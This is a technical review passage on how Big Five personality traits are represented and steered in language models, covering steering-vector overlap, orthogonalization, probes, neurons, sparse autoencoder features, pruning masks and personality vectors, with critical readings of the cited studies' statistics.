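In *The General Factor of Personality*, van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010) pooled Big Five correlations from 212 samples totaling 144,117 people and corrected them for measurement noise. With neuroticism reversed as emotional stability, all ten correlations were positive. They ranged from .17, between openness and emotional stability, to .43, for three pairs: openness and extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and conscientiousness and emotional stability.

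A real general factor of personality would produce this pattern, but so would flattering answers. Psychologists try to separate the two by comparing raters. If mothers overstate all of their sons' virtues, their ratings of kindness and diligence will correlate, but their ratings of kindness should not predict friends' ratings of diligence.

Studies that combine several raters conflict on whether the Big Five traits are correlated. *Towards Understanding Assessments of the Big Five* (Biesanz and West, 2004) found that the traits were correlated within one type of rater but not across self, peer and parent ratings. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five in a Multi-Informant Sample* (DeYoung, 2006) still found two broad groups of traits, stability and plasticity. Studies of steered models have a similar problem when one LLM judge rates all five traits, because correlations between the ratings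 may come from the judge.

### What an overlap does to steering

If the extraversion direction is (1, 0) and the openness direction is (.5, .87), both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is .5. Adding 4 units of the extraversion direction to an activation then raises its projection onto openness by 4 × .5 = 2.

Orthogonalization makes the directions perpendicular. One way is to subtract from the extraversion direction the part that lies along openness:

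(1, 0) − .5 × (.5, .87) = (.75, −.43)

The result has a length of .87, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (.87, −.5). Adding 4 units of this new direction leaves the projection onto openness unchanged and raises the projection onto the original extraversion direction by about 3.5 instead of 4, so 87% of the increase remains. This percentage falls as the overlap grows, and would be only 60% at a cosine similarity of .8.

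This procedure treats the two traits unequally because it leaves the openness direction unchanged. A symmetric method turns both directions by the same amount. Here they are 60 degrees apart, so each turns 15 degrees outward to make them perpendicular and keeps 97% of its strength along its original direction.

### A table of cosine similarities

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* includes a table of cosine similarities for all ten pairs of Big Five directions. The researchers used BIG5-CHAT, a dataset of texts labeled as high or low on a Big Five trait, with 5,000 texts for each end of each trait. They computed a difference of means at every layer and combined the layers into one direction per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated the two ends well. They don't say which model the table describes, but their main model was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

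The table below sets these values next to the human correlations, with neuroticism reversed in both.

| Pair | Correlation in people | Cosine similarity in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, openness | .43 | .68 |
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | .36 | .55 |
| Openness, emotional stability | .17 | .48 |
| Extraversion, emotional stability | .36 | .46 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | .43 | .41 |
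| Agreeableness, openness | .21 | .37 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | .43 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness, openness | .20 | .33 |
| Agreeableness, extraversion | .26 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | .29 | .04 |

Nine of the ten similarities are far higher than random directions would give. The researchers also report that three principal components explain 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions in four models, and conclude that personality occupies a shared, low-dimensional subspace. These percentages are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because principal component analysis normally centers the data first, which leaves five vectors with at most four dimensions. Three components would then explain 75% of the variance even if the five directions were perpendicular and equally long.

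Making all the directions perpendicular weakened the steering substantially, so the researchers did this only for pairs with a similarity above .5 or below -.5. In the table, those pairs are extraversion with openness and agreeableness with neuroticism. They argue that some of the overlap is shared meaning that the model needs to produce coherent text.

### Spillover that survives orthogonalization

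In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, three members of the same group (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested this more systematically by steering LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct up and down on each trait. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to interview-style questions from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. The effect on a trait is its score after upward steering minus its score after downward steering, so it can't exceed 4 points.

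They compared the original directions with five altered sets. One set kept part of every strong overlap, and another used the symmetric method to make all five directions perpendicular. The table averages the results over the five steered traits. "Largest spillover" is the biggest change, up or down, in any trait other than the steered one.

| Directions | LLaMA, steered trait | LLaMA, largest spillover | Ministral, steered trait | Ministral, largest spillover |
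|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Strong overlaps reduced | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| All perpendicular | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Making the directions perpendicular reduced the largest spillover by about 7% in LLaMA and 15% in Ministral. When Bhandari and colleagues steered LLaMA with the perpendicular openness vector, three other traits still changed about as much as openness did. Openness changed by 2.9 points, extraversion by 3.0, neuroticism by −3.0 and agreeableness by 2.7.

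The largest change among the other four traits shows only the worst case. With perpendicular directions, the average change in those traits was 2.18 points in LLaMA and 1.75 in Ministral, still more than two thirds of the effect on the steered trait.

The neuroticism vector hardly changed Ministral's neuroticism in any condition. In the group's earlier study, the unsteered model already had the lowest possible neuroticism score, 1.0, so downward steering could not lower it.

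Two of the five alterations were nearly the same. "Soft whitening" should only weaken the overlaps, but in LLaMA it reduced every cosine similarity to practically zero. This is nearly what the symmetric method did, and the two methods gave almost identical results.

The greedy method, which subtracts overlaps one trait at a time, deserves more attention than Bhandari and colleagues give it. They conclude that the traits lose their meaning because the results depend on the order in which the traits are processed. The method moved LLaMA's conscientiousness and extraversion the wrong way, by −3.00 and −3.13 points, but these effects are as strong as they were before the subtraction. Standard software for this calculation can return a vector pointing backward, which multiplying by −1 would fix.

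If we ignore the reversal, the greedy method had the least spillover in LLaMA, averaging 1.61 points. Its conscientiousness vector changed openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by no more than 0.22 points each, but changed extraversion by 2.33. In Ministral, the average spillover fell only to 1.60. Orthogonalization can therefore reduce spillover substantially for some traits, depending on which overlap it removes from which direction.

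Bhandari and colleagues also report a loss of fluency. For extraversion in LLaMA, the fluency score fell from 4.9 to 3.8 for upward steering and from 4.3 to 3.6 for downward steering. The higher scores come from the earlier study, not a new run. That study's printed prompt for rating fluency also asks the judge to rate the personality trait, which is probably a copying error but makes the scores hard to interpret.

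### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Orthogonalization controls the angle between two steering vectors, but spillover depends on a different angle. Let v_E be the extraversion vector and v_O the openness vector. Let g_O be the direction in which the judge's openness score rises fastest, after everything that the later layers do to the activation. For small steering coefficients,

change in openness score ≈ α × (g_O · v_E)

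The openness vector v_O does not appear in this formula. Suppose v_E is (1, 0), v_O is (0, 1) and g_O is (.6, .8). The two steering vectors are perpendicular, but with α = 1, steering extraversion still raises the openness score by .6, compared with .8 for steering openness itself. Setting v_E · v_O to zero prevents spillover only if g_O points the same way as v_O, which a difference of means does not guarantee.

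The same behavior can also express several traits. A cheerful, interested reply to a question about a party is evidence of extraversion, openness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, so even a perfect judge would raise several scores.

Strong steering can make spillover between traits look worse. Suppose each unit of steering moves the target trait's score by 2 points and another trait's by 1. At one unit, the spillover is half the target effect. At four units, both effects have reached the 4-point maximum, so the spillover seems as large as the target effect. Many of the effects in LLaMA were around 3 points, so Bhandari and colleagues may have steered strongly enough to run into this limit. Repeating the comparison with weaker steering would show how much of the apparent spillover comes from the limit.

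Their procedure may also have restored some of the overlap between directions. The earlier pipeline projects every direction onto a few shared principal components before steering, and they kept this subspace fixed across conditions. Five perpendicular vectors can't remain perpendicular after projection into fewer than five dimensions. That would apply here if they projected the directions after orthogonalizing them and kept only three or four components.

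### How separate fitting creates overlap

A large cosine similarity doesn't have to mean that the model represents two traits in overlapping ways. Suppose it represents them along perpendicular directions of equal length, u₁ and u₂. For a text with trait scores s₁ and s₂, the activation is

h = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + noise

Now suppose the scores have equal variance and correlate at .5 in the texts that a researcher uses. Texts that are 1 point higher on the first trait are then, on average, half a point higher on the second. If the researcher looks at one trait at a time, the average change in activation per point is

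- first trait: u₁ + .5u₂
- second trait: .5u₁ + u₂

The cosine similarity between these two directions is (.5 + .5) / (1 + .25) = .8, although the model's own directions are perpendicular. Regressing the activations on both scores together would recover u₁ and u₂, because it compares texts that differ on one trait but not the other.

If two traits have a correlation of ρ in the texts, fitting their directions separately gives a cosine similarity of 2ρ / (1 + ρ²). With the human correlation of .43 between extraversion and openness, that is .73, close to the .68 in the model. Human-like correlations in the texts would therefore be enough to produce this overlap, even if the underlying directions had none. But the same formula predicts .53 for conscientiousness and extraversion, and the model's value is .04, so human-like correlations in the texts can't explain the whole table.

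Unlike differences of means, separate probes that each predict one trait from the activations recover the perpendicular directions when there is no noise, because each probe's weights subtract the other trait's contribution. With noise as large as the trait signals, the cosine similarity between the two probes in this example would be .53. Probes should therefore overlap less than differences of means computed from the same texts, but they may still overlap.

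The published overlaps are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* used a separate difference of means for each trait, computed on BIG5-CHAT. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* used separate probes on the same dataset, and the probe directions also overlap, most noticeably for extraversion and openness. Both sets of directions could reflect correlations in the dataset.

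Frising and Balcells also fitted each trait separately, and they suspect that averaging over many questionnaire items and characters produces an "average personality" that corresponds to little in the model. Their 406 characters have scores on all five traits, so a joint regression on that data would be a good test. Hsu and colleagues reduced the problem differently, by randomizing a fictional person's answers on every trait except the one they were studying.

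### Retraining each probe on steered activations

Sequential Adaptive Steering, the method in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trains each new probe on activations already steered by the earlier ones. It varies the steering strength at random and mixes in unsteered activations. This training makes the probes for different traits less alike.

This reduces overlap because the formula for a probe divides the difference between the groups in each number by that number's variance. Suppose the first probe points along (1, 0), and the high and low groups for the second trait differ by (.5, 1), with a variance of 1 in both numbers. The second probe is then proportional to (.5, 1), and its cosine similarity with the first is .45. If random steering along the first direction adds variation unrelated to the second trait, raising the variance of the first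 number to 10, the second probe gives that number less weight. It becomes proportional to (.05, 1), and the similarity falls to .05.

The main test was to raise extraversion and neuroticism while lowering agreeableness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to a language model, and high values suggest that the text is incoherent.

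| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Retrained probes | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Randomly chosen layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Retraining clearly helped, but overlap alone doesn't explain why the separate probes failed. We can use the cosine similarities in the earlier table to estimate roughly what would happen if each trait were pushed one unit in the desired direction. Extraversion would move only 0.30 units, because the other two pushes work against it. Those two would reinforce each other, moving neuroticism by 1.10 units and agreeableness by −1.31. In the experiment, the separate probes barely moved any of the three traits and nearly tripled the perplexity. A better explanation is the one the researchers give, that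 the first vector shifted the activations.

The choice of layer mattered about as much as the retraining, since using random layers produced almost no change. The low cosine similarities between the retrained probes result from how the researchers trained them, so we can't infer from them how the unaltered model arranges the traits.

### Orthogonality as a training objective

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes the most direct claim that personality traits are independent inside a model. Its system, the Soul Engine, is built on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Wang froze the first 20 of the model's 24 layers, trained the last four, and added a linear layer that predicts five trait scores from the final activation. Another language model provided the scores for each character.

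The training objective includes a penalty on the linear layer's weights, W:

‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the five trait directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Training therefore pushes the directions toward being perpendicular, whatever the original model looked like. Wang nevertheless presents orthogonality as the most significant discovery. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of characters, colored by their openness scores. Because the plot shows only one trait, it can't show how two traits relate, and the paper gives no cosine similarities between traits.

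Wang also reports a mean squared error of .0113 on scores from 0 to 1 and describes this as about 99% accuracy. The paper doesn't report the variance of the scores, which is the error that always guessing the average would give. If the scores had a standard deviation of .11, that error would be .0121, close to Wang's result. The steering experiments used whole characters, such as a villain minus a neutral persona, so they didn't measure whether changing one trait leaves the others unchanged.

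### Combinations of traits

If traits combine by addition, the direction for someone who is both imaginative and logical should be the sum of the two separate directions. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight tendencies from Carl Jung's typology instead of the Big Five. The eight are the introverted and extraverted forms of thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition.

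The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write self-descriptions as more than 2,100 fictional characters. Smaller models then played these characters and answered a questionnaire on the eight functions. For each function, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations of the ten highest and ten lowest scorers. Steering worked on all eight functions in three models, but unevenly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it moved the score for extraverted feeling between 39.7 and 92.4 out of 100, but moved extraverted thinking by only 11.6 points.

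For a joint target, Zai and colleagues ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and extracted a new direction in the same way. They then looked for the weights that best reproduce it from the two single directions:

u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

Across twelve joint targets, the two matching functions reproduced the joint direction better than unrelated functions did, but a substantial part was left over.

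If activations depended linearly on the scores, the joint direction would lie almost entirely in the plane of the two single-function directions, because the covariance of the activations with a sum of two scores is the sum of the two separate covariances. The part outside that plane could be a real interaction, something about being imaginative and logical together that neither tendency has alone. It could also be noise, since each direction depends on just 20 characters and the joint ranking selects different ones. Extracting the same single-function direction from two separate sets of characters would show how large a remainder to expect by chance.

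### Curved arrangements of personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) question whether straight directions are suitable. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about 2,000 persona descriptions and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. Allowing for curvature, they found that the personas varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. That is more than the Big Five's five dimensions, but many of the descriptions name a profession, so the number doesn't reflect personality traits alone.

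They then measured the straight-line distance between two personas' activations. They also measured the shortest route between the two through neighboring personas, counting steps in rarely used directions as longer.

To see which distance reflects behavior better, Xu and colleagues used answers to situational questions to build sets of three personas. In each set, the second persona behaved similarly to the first, and the third behaved very differently. A distance measure succeeds if it places the first persona closer to the second than to the third, and random guessing would succeed half the time.

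The straight-line measure succeeded in 62.1% of the sets for Llama, and the route through neighbors succeeded in 68.2%. The route through neighbors also did better in Qwen and Mistral, by 5.5 and 5.1 points. This advantage is consistent but modest, and both measures were still often wrong, even though the third persona always behaved at least three times as differently as the second.

Curvature would affect spillover because the direction for "more agreeable" could differ between personas. A vector that raises only agreeableness in a cautious doctor persona might also change openness in a fictional villain. The cosine similarity between two trait directions averages over these differences. Bhandari and colleagues used neutral prompts, so their experiments can't show whether spillover depends on the starting persona. Adding the same vector to the model under different personas would test this.

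### The human pattern, or good against bad

The simplest explanation for the overlaps is that every direction contains some of the difference between an admirable and an unpleasant character. If so, steering toward a desirable trait should raise the other desirable traits and lower neuroticism, and steering toward neuroticism should lower the desirable traits. With perpendicular directions, the effects matched this prediction in 18 of 20 cases in LLaMA and all 20 in Ministral.

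However, the signs fit a human-like arrangement as well as they fit this explanation, because all ten human correlations are also positive once neuroticism is reversed. The sizes of the overlaps are more informative. Across the ten pairs in the table, the human values and the model's cosine similarities correlate at only .32. If neuroticism keeps its original sign, the correlation rises to .92, just because the same four pairs are then negative in both columns. A study could report either number as its match with human data, but .92 would be misleading, and ten pairs are too few to conclude much from .32.

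A general factor is slightly stronger in the model than in people. One component accounts for about 45% of the variance in the human correlations and about 52% in the model's cosine similarities.

Conscientiousness and extraversion are the exception. Their directions are almost perpendicular in the model, and both contrary cases of spillover in LLaMA involve this pair. Steering toward conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.11 points, and steering toward extraversion lowered conscientiousness by 0.38. Neither a general contrast between good and bad traits nor the human correlation of .29 can explain this. The pattern looks more like the stereotype of the quiet, diligent worker, although Ministral did not show it. Results for the steered models in Blas and colleagues' study were also mixed, matching the human pattern of stability and plasticity in fewer than half of the checks.

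The ratings may be biased toward desirable answers. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the judge gave LLaMA's answers higher fluency scores at the desirable end of all five traits. For neuroticism, calm answers scored 5.0 and anxious answers scored 3.4. Anxious text may really be less fluent, or the judge may have marked it down for being unpleasant.

Traits also overlap when they are measured with questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. The first component correlated strongly with questionnaires as different as a measure of empathy and the HEXACO personality test. Part of its size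 comes from the method, because keeping only the main dimension of each questionnaire discards much of what distinguishes the questionnaires from one another.

To interpret the component, three psychology students rated what agreeing with each item would imply about a person. Items about inner experience had higher scores on the component (standardized coefficient .23) and socially desirable items had lower scores (−.41), each after adjusting for the other five properties in the analysis. The component therefore seems to be partly about looking good and partly about a model's readiness to claim feelings and bodily sensations, but all six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items.

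This component describes differences between models, not directions inside one model. But a steering vector that makes a model more likely to claim an inner life could change its answers both to "Get stressed out easily" and to items about imagination or sympathy. On a questionnaire, that would look like spillover between neuroticism, openness and agreeableness. Plisiecki and colleagues also had the models answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming to have them. Steering experiments could include the same condition.

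Researchers could also separate each trait from its desirability when they extract the directions. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe similar behavior, as do "generous" and "extravagant", but the first word in each pair is praise and the second is criticism. A direction computed from thrifty and stingy characters on one side, and generous and extravagant ones on the other, would contain much less of the difference between desirable and undesirable. If directions built this way for all five traits still overlapped, desirability could not be the main reason for the overlap.

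## Acting on neurons, features and weights instead of directions

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, regardless of which parts of the model normally write to it. Researchers can also alter those parts directly, whether they are neurons, attention heads or weights. They hope this will give more precise control and provide evidence about where in the model a trait comes from.

### What each intervention changes

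Every layer writes to the residual stream twice. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network with thousands of neurons processes each token separately. In Llama models, a neuron computes two numbers, n and g, from the token's activation and adds

n × g × w

to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector belonging to that neuron. Researchers usually treat n as the neuron's value. If they raise it by 1, they add g × w. Since g varies between tokens and can be negative, the same change can push one token's activation along w and the next one's against it. Steering would add the same vector to both.

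An attention head outputs a vector that is shorter than the residual stream vector (128 numbers in Llama-3-8B), and a fixed matrix converts it into an addition to the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector to the head's output is therefore equivalent to ordinary steering, limited to the directions the head can write to.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few vectors, called features, chosen from a list of tens of thousands. Researchers train it without trait labels and hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its vector to the activations, so it differs from steering with a difference of means only in where the vector comes from.

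Changing the weights has a less uniform effect. If a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W, an update ΔW changes the output from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The extra term depends on x, so the update can have a strong effect in one context and almost none in another.

### Neurons that favor one end of a trait

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active more often at one end of a trait than at the other. They needed many situations in which, for example, outgoing and withdrawn people would react differently. They used ChatGPT to write these by combining behaviors from a 300-item personality questionnaire with topics such as technology and the arts. The dataset, PersonalityBench, has 180,000 open-ended questions, about 36,000 for each Big Five trait. A separate test set has about 90 questions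 per trait.

They found the neurons for each trait in three steps:

1. The model answered the questions as a person high on the trait and as a person low on it.
2. For every neuron, the researchers calculated the share of generated tokens on which its value was positive. If the share is 60% in the high answers and 40% in the low ones, the difference, δ, is .20.
3. They assigned neurons with a δ above .10 to the high end and those below −.10 to the low end.

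In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, this gave about 20,000 neurons per trait, or roughly 4% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward networks.

To raise a trait, Deng and colleagues cut any positive value of a low-end neuron to zero and increased the values of the high-end neurons:

new value = old value + γ × a₉₅ × f(δ)

Here γ sets the overall strength, and a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual values, which keeps the change in proportion to its normal range. The weight f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − .15))) is larger for neurons that better distinguish the two ends of the trait. It is .38 for a δ of .10 and .82 for a δ of .30. With the paper's γ of 1.4 and an a₉₅ of 2, neurons with these δ values would rise by about 1.1 and 2.3. To lower the trait, the method swaps the two groups of neurons.

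ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they expressed the intended end of the trait and on fluency. The table shows the sum of the ratings for the two ends, so the maximum is 10.

| Method | Average trait score | Neuroticism | Openness | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing neurons | 9.43 | 9.92 | 8.50 | 9.86 |
| Personality Prompting | 9.43 | 9.54 | 9.21 | 9.92 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 7.18 | 6.31 | 9.94 |
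| Activation addition | 8.20 | 8.90 | 8.52 | 8.87 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.42 | 9.66 | 9.84 |

Deng and colleagues' neuron method and Personality Prompting, which only requires a detailed description of the trait, both nearly match fine-tuning without any training, though Deng and colleagues emphasize this only for their own method. The neuron method was more consistent, with a variance of .49 between answers compared with .83 for Personality Prompting. Five human judges who ranked answers to 200 questions also saw little difference, giving average ranks of 2.27 for neurons, 2.32 for Personality Prompting and 2.37 for fine-tuning. The neuron method beat both kinds of prompt on every trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three traits in Mistral-7B-Instruct and on two in Gemma-2-9B.

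Activation addition, the steering method in this comparison, contrasts opposing prompts at a single layer. It is a weak substitute for the difference-of-means vectors that Blas and colleagues computed from hundreds of statements, so the table doesn't show that neurons are a better target than directions.

Changing the neurons had a modest effect on other abilities, except that raising neuroticism lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 76.5% to 69.5%. The model's explanations became anxious and hesitant, so the personality change itself may have caused the errors.

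More of the selected neurons are in the later layers, but changing those in the early and middle layers had a larger effect on the trait. Cintas and colleagues likewise found traits easiest to read in late layers, while steering usually works best in earlier ones. A neuron whose activity depends on a trait may reflect the personality the model is already expressing without helping to produce it. Deng and colleagues' ablations varied the strength, weighting, threshold and layers, but did not include changing 20,000 randomly chosen neurons by the same amounts, which would help show how much the selection matters.

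### Attention heads and individual people

In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead designed their method, Personality Activation Search, to make a model answer like a particular person, who may be only slightly more outgoing than average. They collected Big Five questionnaires from 307,313 people and Short Dark Triad questionnaires from another 18,192, and chose 300 representative people from each group for testing.

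For each person, the researchers turn questionnaire statements into prompts that end in "Yes" or "No" and train a linear probe on every attention head to tell the "Yes" prompts from the "No" prompts. They keep the heads whose probes predict best on held-out statements and add a multiple of each probe's direction to the head's output. They then search between 0 and 10 for the multiple that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

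The main measure is the average gap between the model's answer and the person's on a five-point scale. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap averaged over the Big Five was .88 with Personality Activation Search, 1.19 with examples of the person's answers in the prompt, and 1.41 with Personality Prompting. GPT-4o with examples in the prompt matched the .88 and did clearly better on the Dark Triad. Zhu and colleagues' claim that their method outperforms GPT-4o is true only of GPT-4o with Personality Prompting. A baseline that gives everyone the average person's answers would help show how much of the result comes from matching each individual.

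When Deng and colleagues used the same method to push traits to their extremes, it came last, with an average score of 6.93 out of 10. A method that changes nothing would score about 6 if the judge rated the two ends as mirror images. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a small shift can bring a model closer to a moderate person while barely moving it toward either extreme. The yes/no prompts may also have lowered the score, since Blas and colleagues found that probes trained on such answers steered poorly too.

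Zhu and colleagues also report better reasoning when they raised conscientiousness. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 73.5% to 74.2%, and fell to 72.8% when they lowered the trait. These changes are smaller than the sampling error of a test with about 1,300 problems. The high-conscientiousness version did better than the low one on all eight reasoning tests, which is more persuasive evidence.

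### One sparse autoencoder feature per trait

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for single features that control a trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one ends with a high-trait reaction and the other with a low-trait reaction. They selected as candidates the features that were active in many more sentences of one kind than of the other. They then steered with each candidate at several strengths and kept those that moved the text steadily from one end of the trait to the other.

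Most candidates failed this second test. Psychologists checked 723 of them and accepted 138, or 19%. One rejected feature was active in 88% of the high-conscientiousness sentences and 10% of the low-conscientiousness ones, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. A language model acting as judge accepted 286 candidates, but only 103 of these were among the psychologists' 138, so automatic checking alone would have let many useless features through.

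The surviving features may not represent whole traits. The agreeableness feature responds to words such as "gently" and "empathy", but the conscientiousness feature responds mostly to periods. A feature that is active at the end of a sentence could encode a summary of the preceding text, but the word lists alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the features on TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models, and compared them with contrastive activation addition, a form of difference-of-means steering. The table gives the share of high-trait choices when steering up and down, and the lowest share of valid answers.

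| Trait | No steering | One feature, up / down | Valid answers | Difference of means, up / down | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .71 | .78 / .63 | 94% | .81 / .42 | 99% |
| Conscientiousness | .87 | .90 / .83 | 96% | .72 / .76 | 80% |
| Extraversion | .45 | .66 / .40 | 97% | .30 / .14 | 86% |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .44 / .10 | 94% | .93 / .13 | 14% |
| Openness | .52 | .54 / .52 | 95% | .61 / .35 | 94% |

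The single features were more dependable than the difference of means, since they moved every trait in the intended direction and rarely made answers invalid. But the comparison favored them, because the researchers applied the difference of means at the layers where they had found the features, with a fixed coefficient of 2 for every trait. At that strength, steering toward neuroticism made the model repeat itself endlessly, which a smaller coefficient might have avoided. For agreeableness and openness, the difference of means moved the scores much further than the single features did, with about as many valid answers.

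Zhang and colleagues also report that steering changes social skills in ways that match human psychology. Steering the extraversion feature, for example, improved "artistic skill" and reduced attention to detail. Some of these results are based on very few questions. Artistic skill rose from 46% to 77% between the two ends of the steering range, which is a change from 6 to 10 correct answers out of 13.

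### Many features at once

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, studied the same model with a different autoencoder, which covers only layer 19. They had the model write 12,000 status updates at different levels of each trait. They averaged the activations for high-trait and low-trait updates, passed both averages through the autoencoder, and ranked the features by the difference. They steered the model by strengthening several high-trait features and weakening several low-trait ones.

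Averaging activations before applying the autoencoder can hide features. Suppose a feature activates only when its input exceeds 1, and its input is 5 in one text and 0 in nine others. The average input is 0.5, so the feature appears inactive, although it responded strongly to one text.

Courtis and Hu searched for the number of features and the strengths that best balanced trait expression against losses on MMLU. The best setting used 13 features for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness. They suggest that extraversion is more concentrated in the model, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the search scored each setting on a limited amount of generated text.

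Human and model judges then compared steered texts with unsteered ones. A comparison counted as correct if the judges picked the steered text as higher on the trait more than 80% of the time.

| Trait | Correct, model judges | Correct, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

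Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. Most traits had their best results at a strength between 15 and 20, and coherence dropped sharply above 20.

Openness was the weakest trait in both autoencoder studies. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models are already so open that it is hard to make them noticeably more so. The TRAIT results are evidence against this, because the same model made high-openness choices only 52% of the time before steering, and steering with a difference of means changed that share by a fair amount. In the study by Deng and colleagues, openness was also the neuron method's weakest trait, while fine-tuning reached an openness score of 9.66 out of 10. The difficulty therefore seems to be finding good neurons or features for openness, which covers things as different as imagination, artistic interests and political liberalism.

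### Removing weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, changed a model's personality by setting many of its weights to zero. They borrowed the procedure from pruning, which researchers normally use to make models smaller. Each weight gets an importance score:

importance = |weight| × average size of its input

The method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of its input on examples of the desired persona. Take a neuron with weights of .5, −.2 and .1. If the average input sizes are 1, 4 and 2 for introverted text, the scores are .5, .8 and .2, so keeping the two highest-scoring weights removes the third. If the sizes are 1, 1 and 6 for extraverted text, the scores are .5, .2 and .6, and the second weight is removed instead. This produces a separate mask for each persona and leaves the stored weights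 unchanged. A contrastive version scores weights by how differently they are used for two opposing personas. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this approach multiplies weights, whereas persona vectors are added to activations.

Ye and colleagues tested role-playing, tendencies such as power-seeking, and the Myers-Briggs types, which classify people by four either-or choices such as introvert or extravert. They did not test the Big Five. When their best method removed 60% of the weights in Llama-2-13B, it produced the intended Myers-Briggs type in 75% of cases.

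The masks for opposite types were almost the same, differing in 1.34% of their entries for introverts and extraverts and 0.75% for intuitive and sensing types. These differences could still be enough to change the model's answers, but most of what pruning does must be common to all the personas. In the middle of the network, the activations for two similar types had a cosine similarity of .97 with each other but only .44 with those of the unpruned model. Removing 60% of the weights may weaken an assistant's balanced, cautious manner whichever persona the mask is for. The study's baselines were prompting, retrieval of examples and fine-tuning. Pruning with ordinary text instead of persona examples would show how much of the effect is specific to the persona.

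A restoration experiment provides better evidence that particular weights matter. After applying a pruning mask for a "perceiving" type to Llama-3-8B, the researchers restored one weight matrix at a time. Restoring one in an early feed-forward network changed the ratio of perceiving to judging answers from 15–4 to 6–13, as in the unpruned model. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer had almost no effect.

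The comparison with prompting is mixed. On two-choice questions about power-seeking, Llama-2-13B chose the target answer 56.5% of the time with the contrastive mask, 41.0% with a prompt and 64.0% after fine-tuning. Guessing would give 50%, so much of the mask's advantage over prompting comes from the prompt scoring below chance. On multiple-choice questions about role-playing, pruning beat prompting by 41.8% to 18.4% for characters from *Friends* and by 55.3% to 42.1% for *Sherlock*.

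Ye and colleagues report that pruning lowers scores by at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU and 2.2 on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations. But the unpruned model scored only 37.8% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall. According to the textbook, such coarse tests may also miss damage to fluency, recall or reasoning.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning

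In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 BIG5-CHAT dialogues per copy. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get a personality vector, then multiplied the vector by a coefficient α and added it to the original weights. For example, if fine-tuning raises a weight from .30 to .34, the vector's entry for that weight is .04. With α = .5 the weight becomes .32, and with α = 2 it becomes .38, which is beyond its fine-tuned value.

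GPT rated the models' answers to interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory. Trait scores rose almost linearly with α (correlations above .9), and the trait became stronger beyond α = 1. With low agreeableness at α = 2, the model wrote "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game." Its ability to follow instructions stayed stable throughout.

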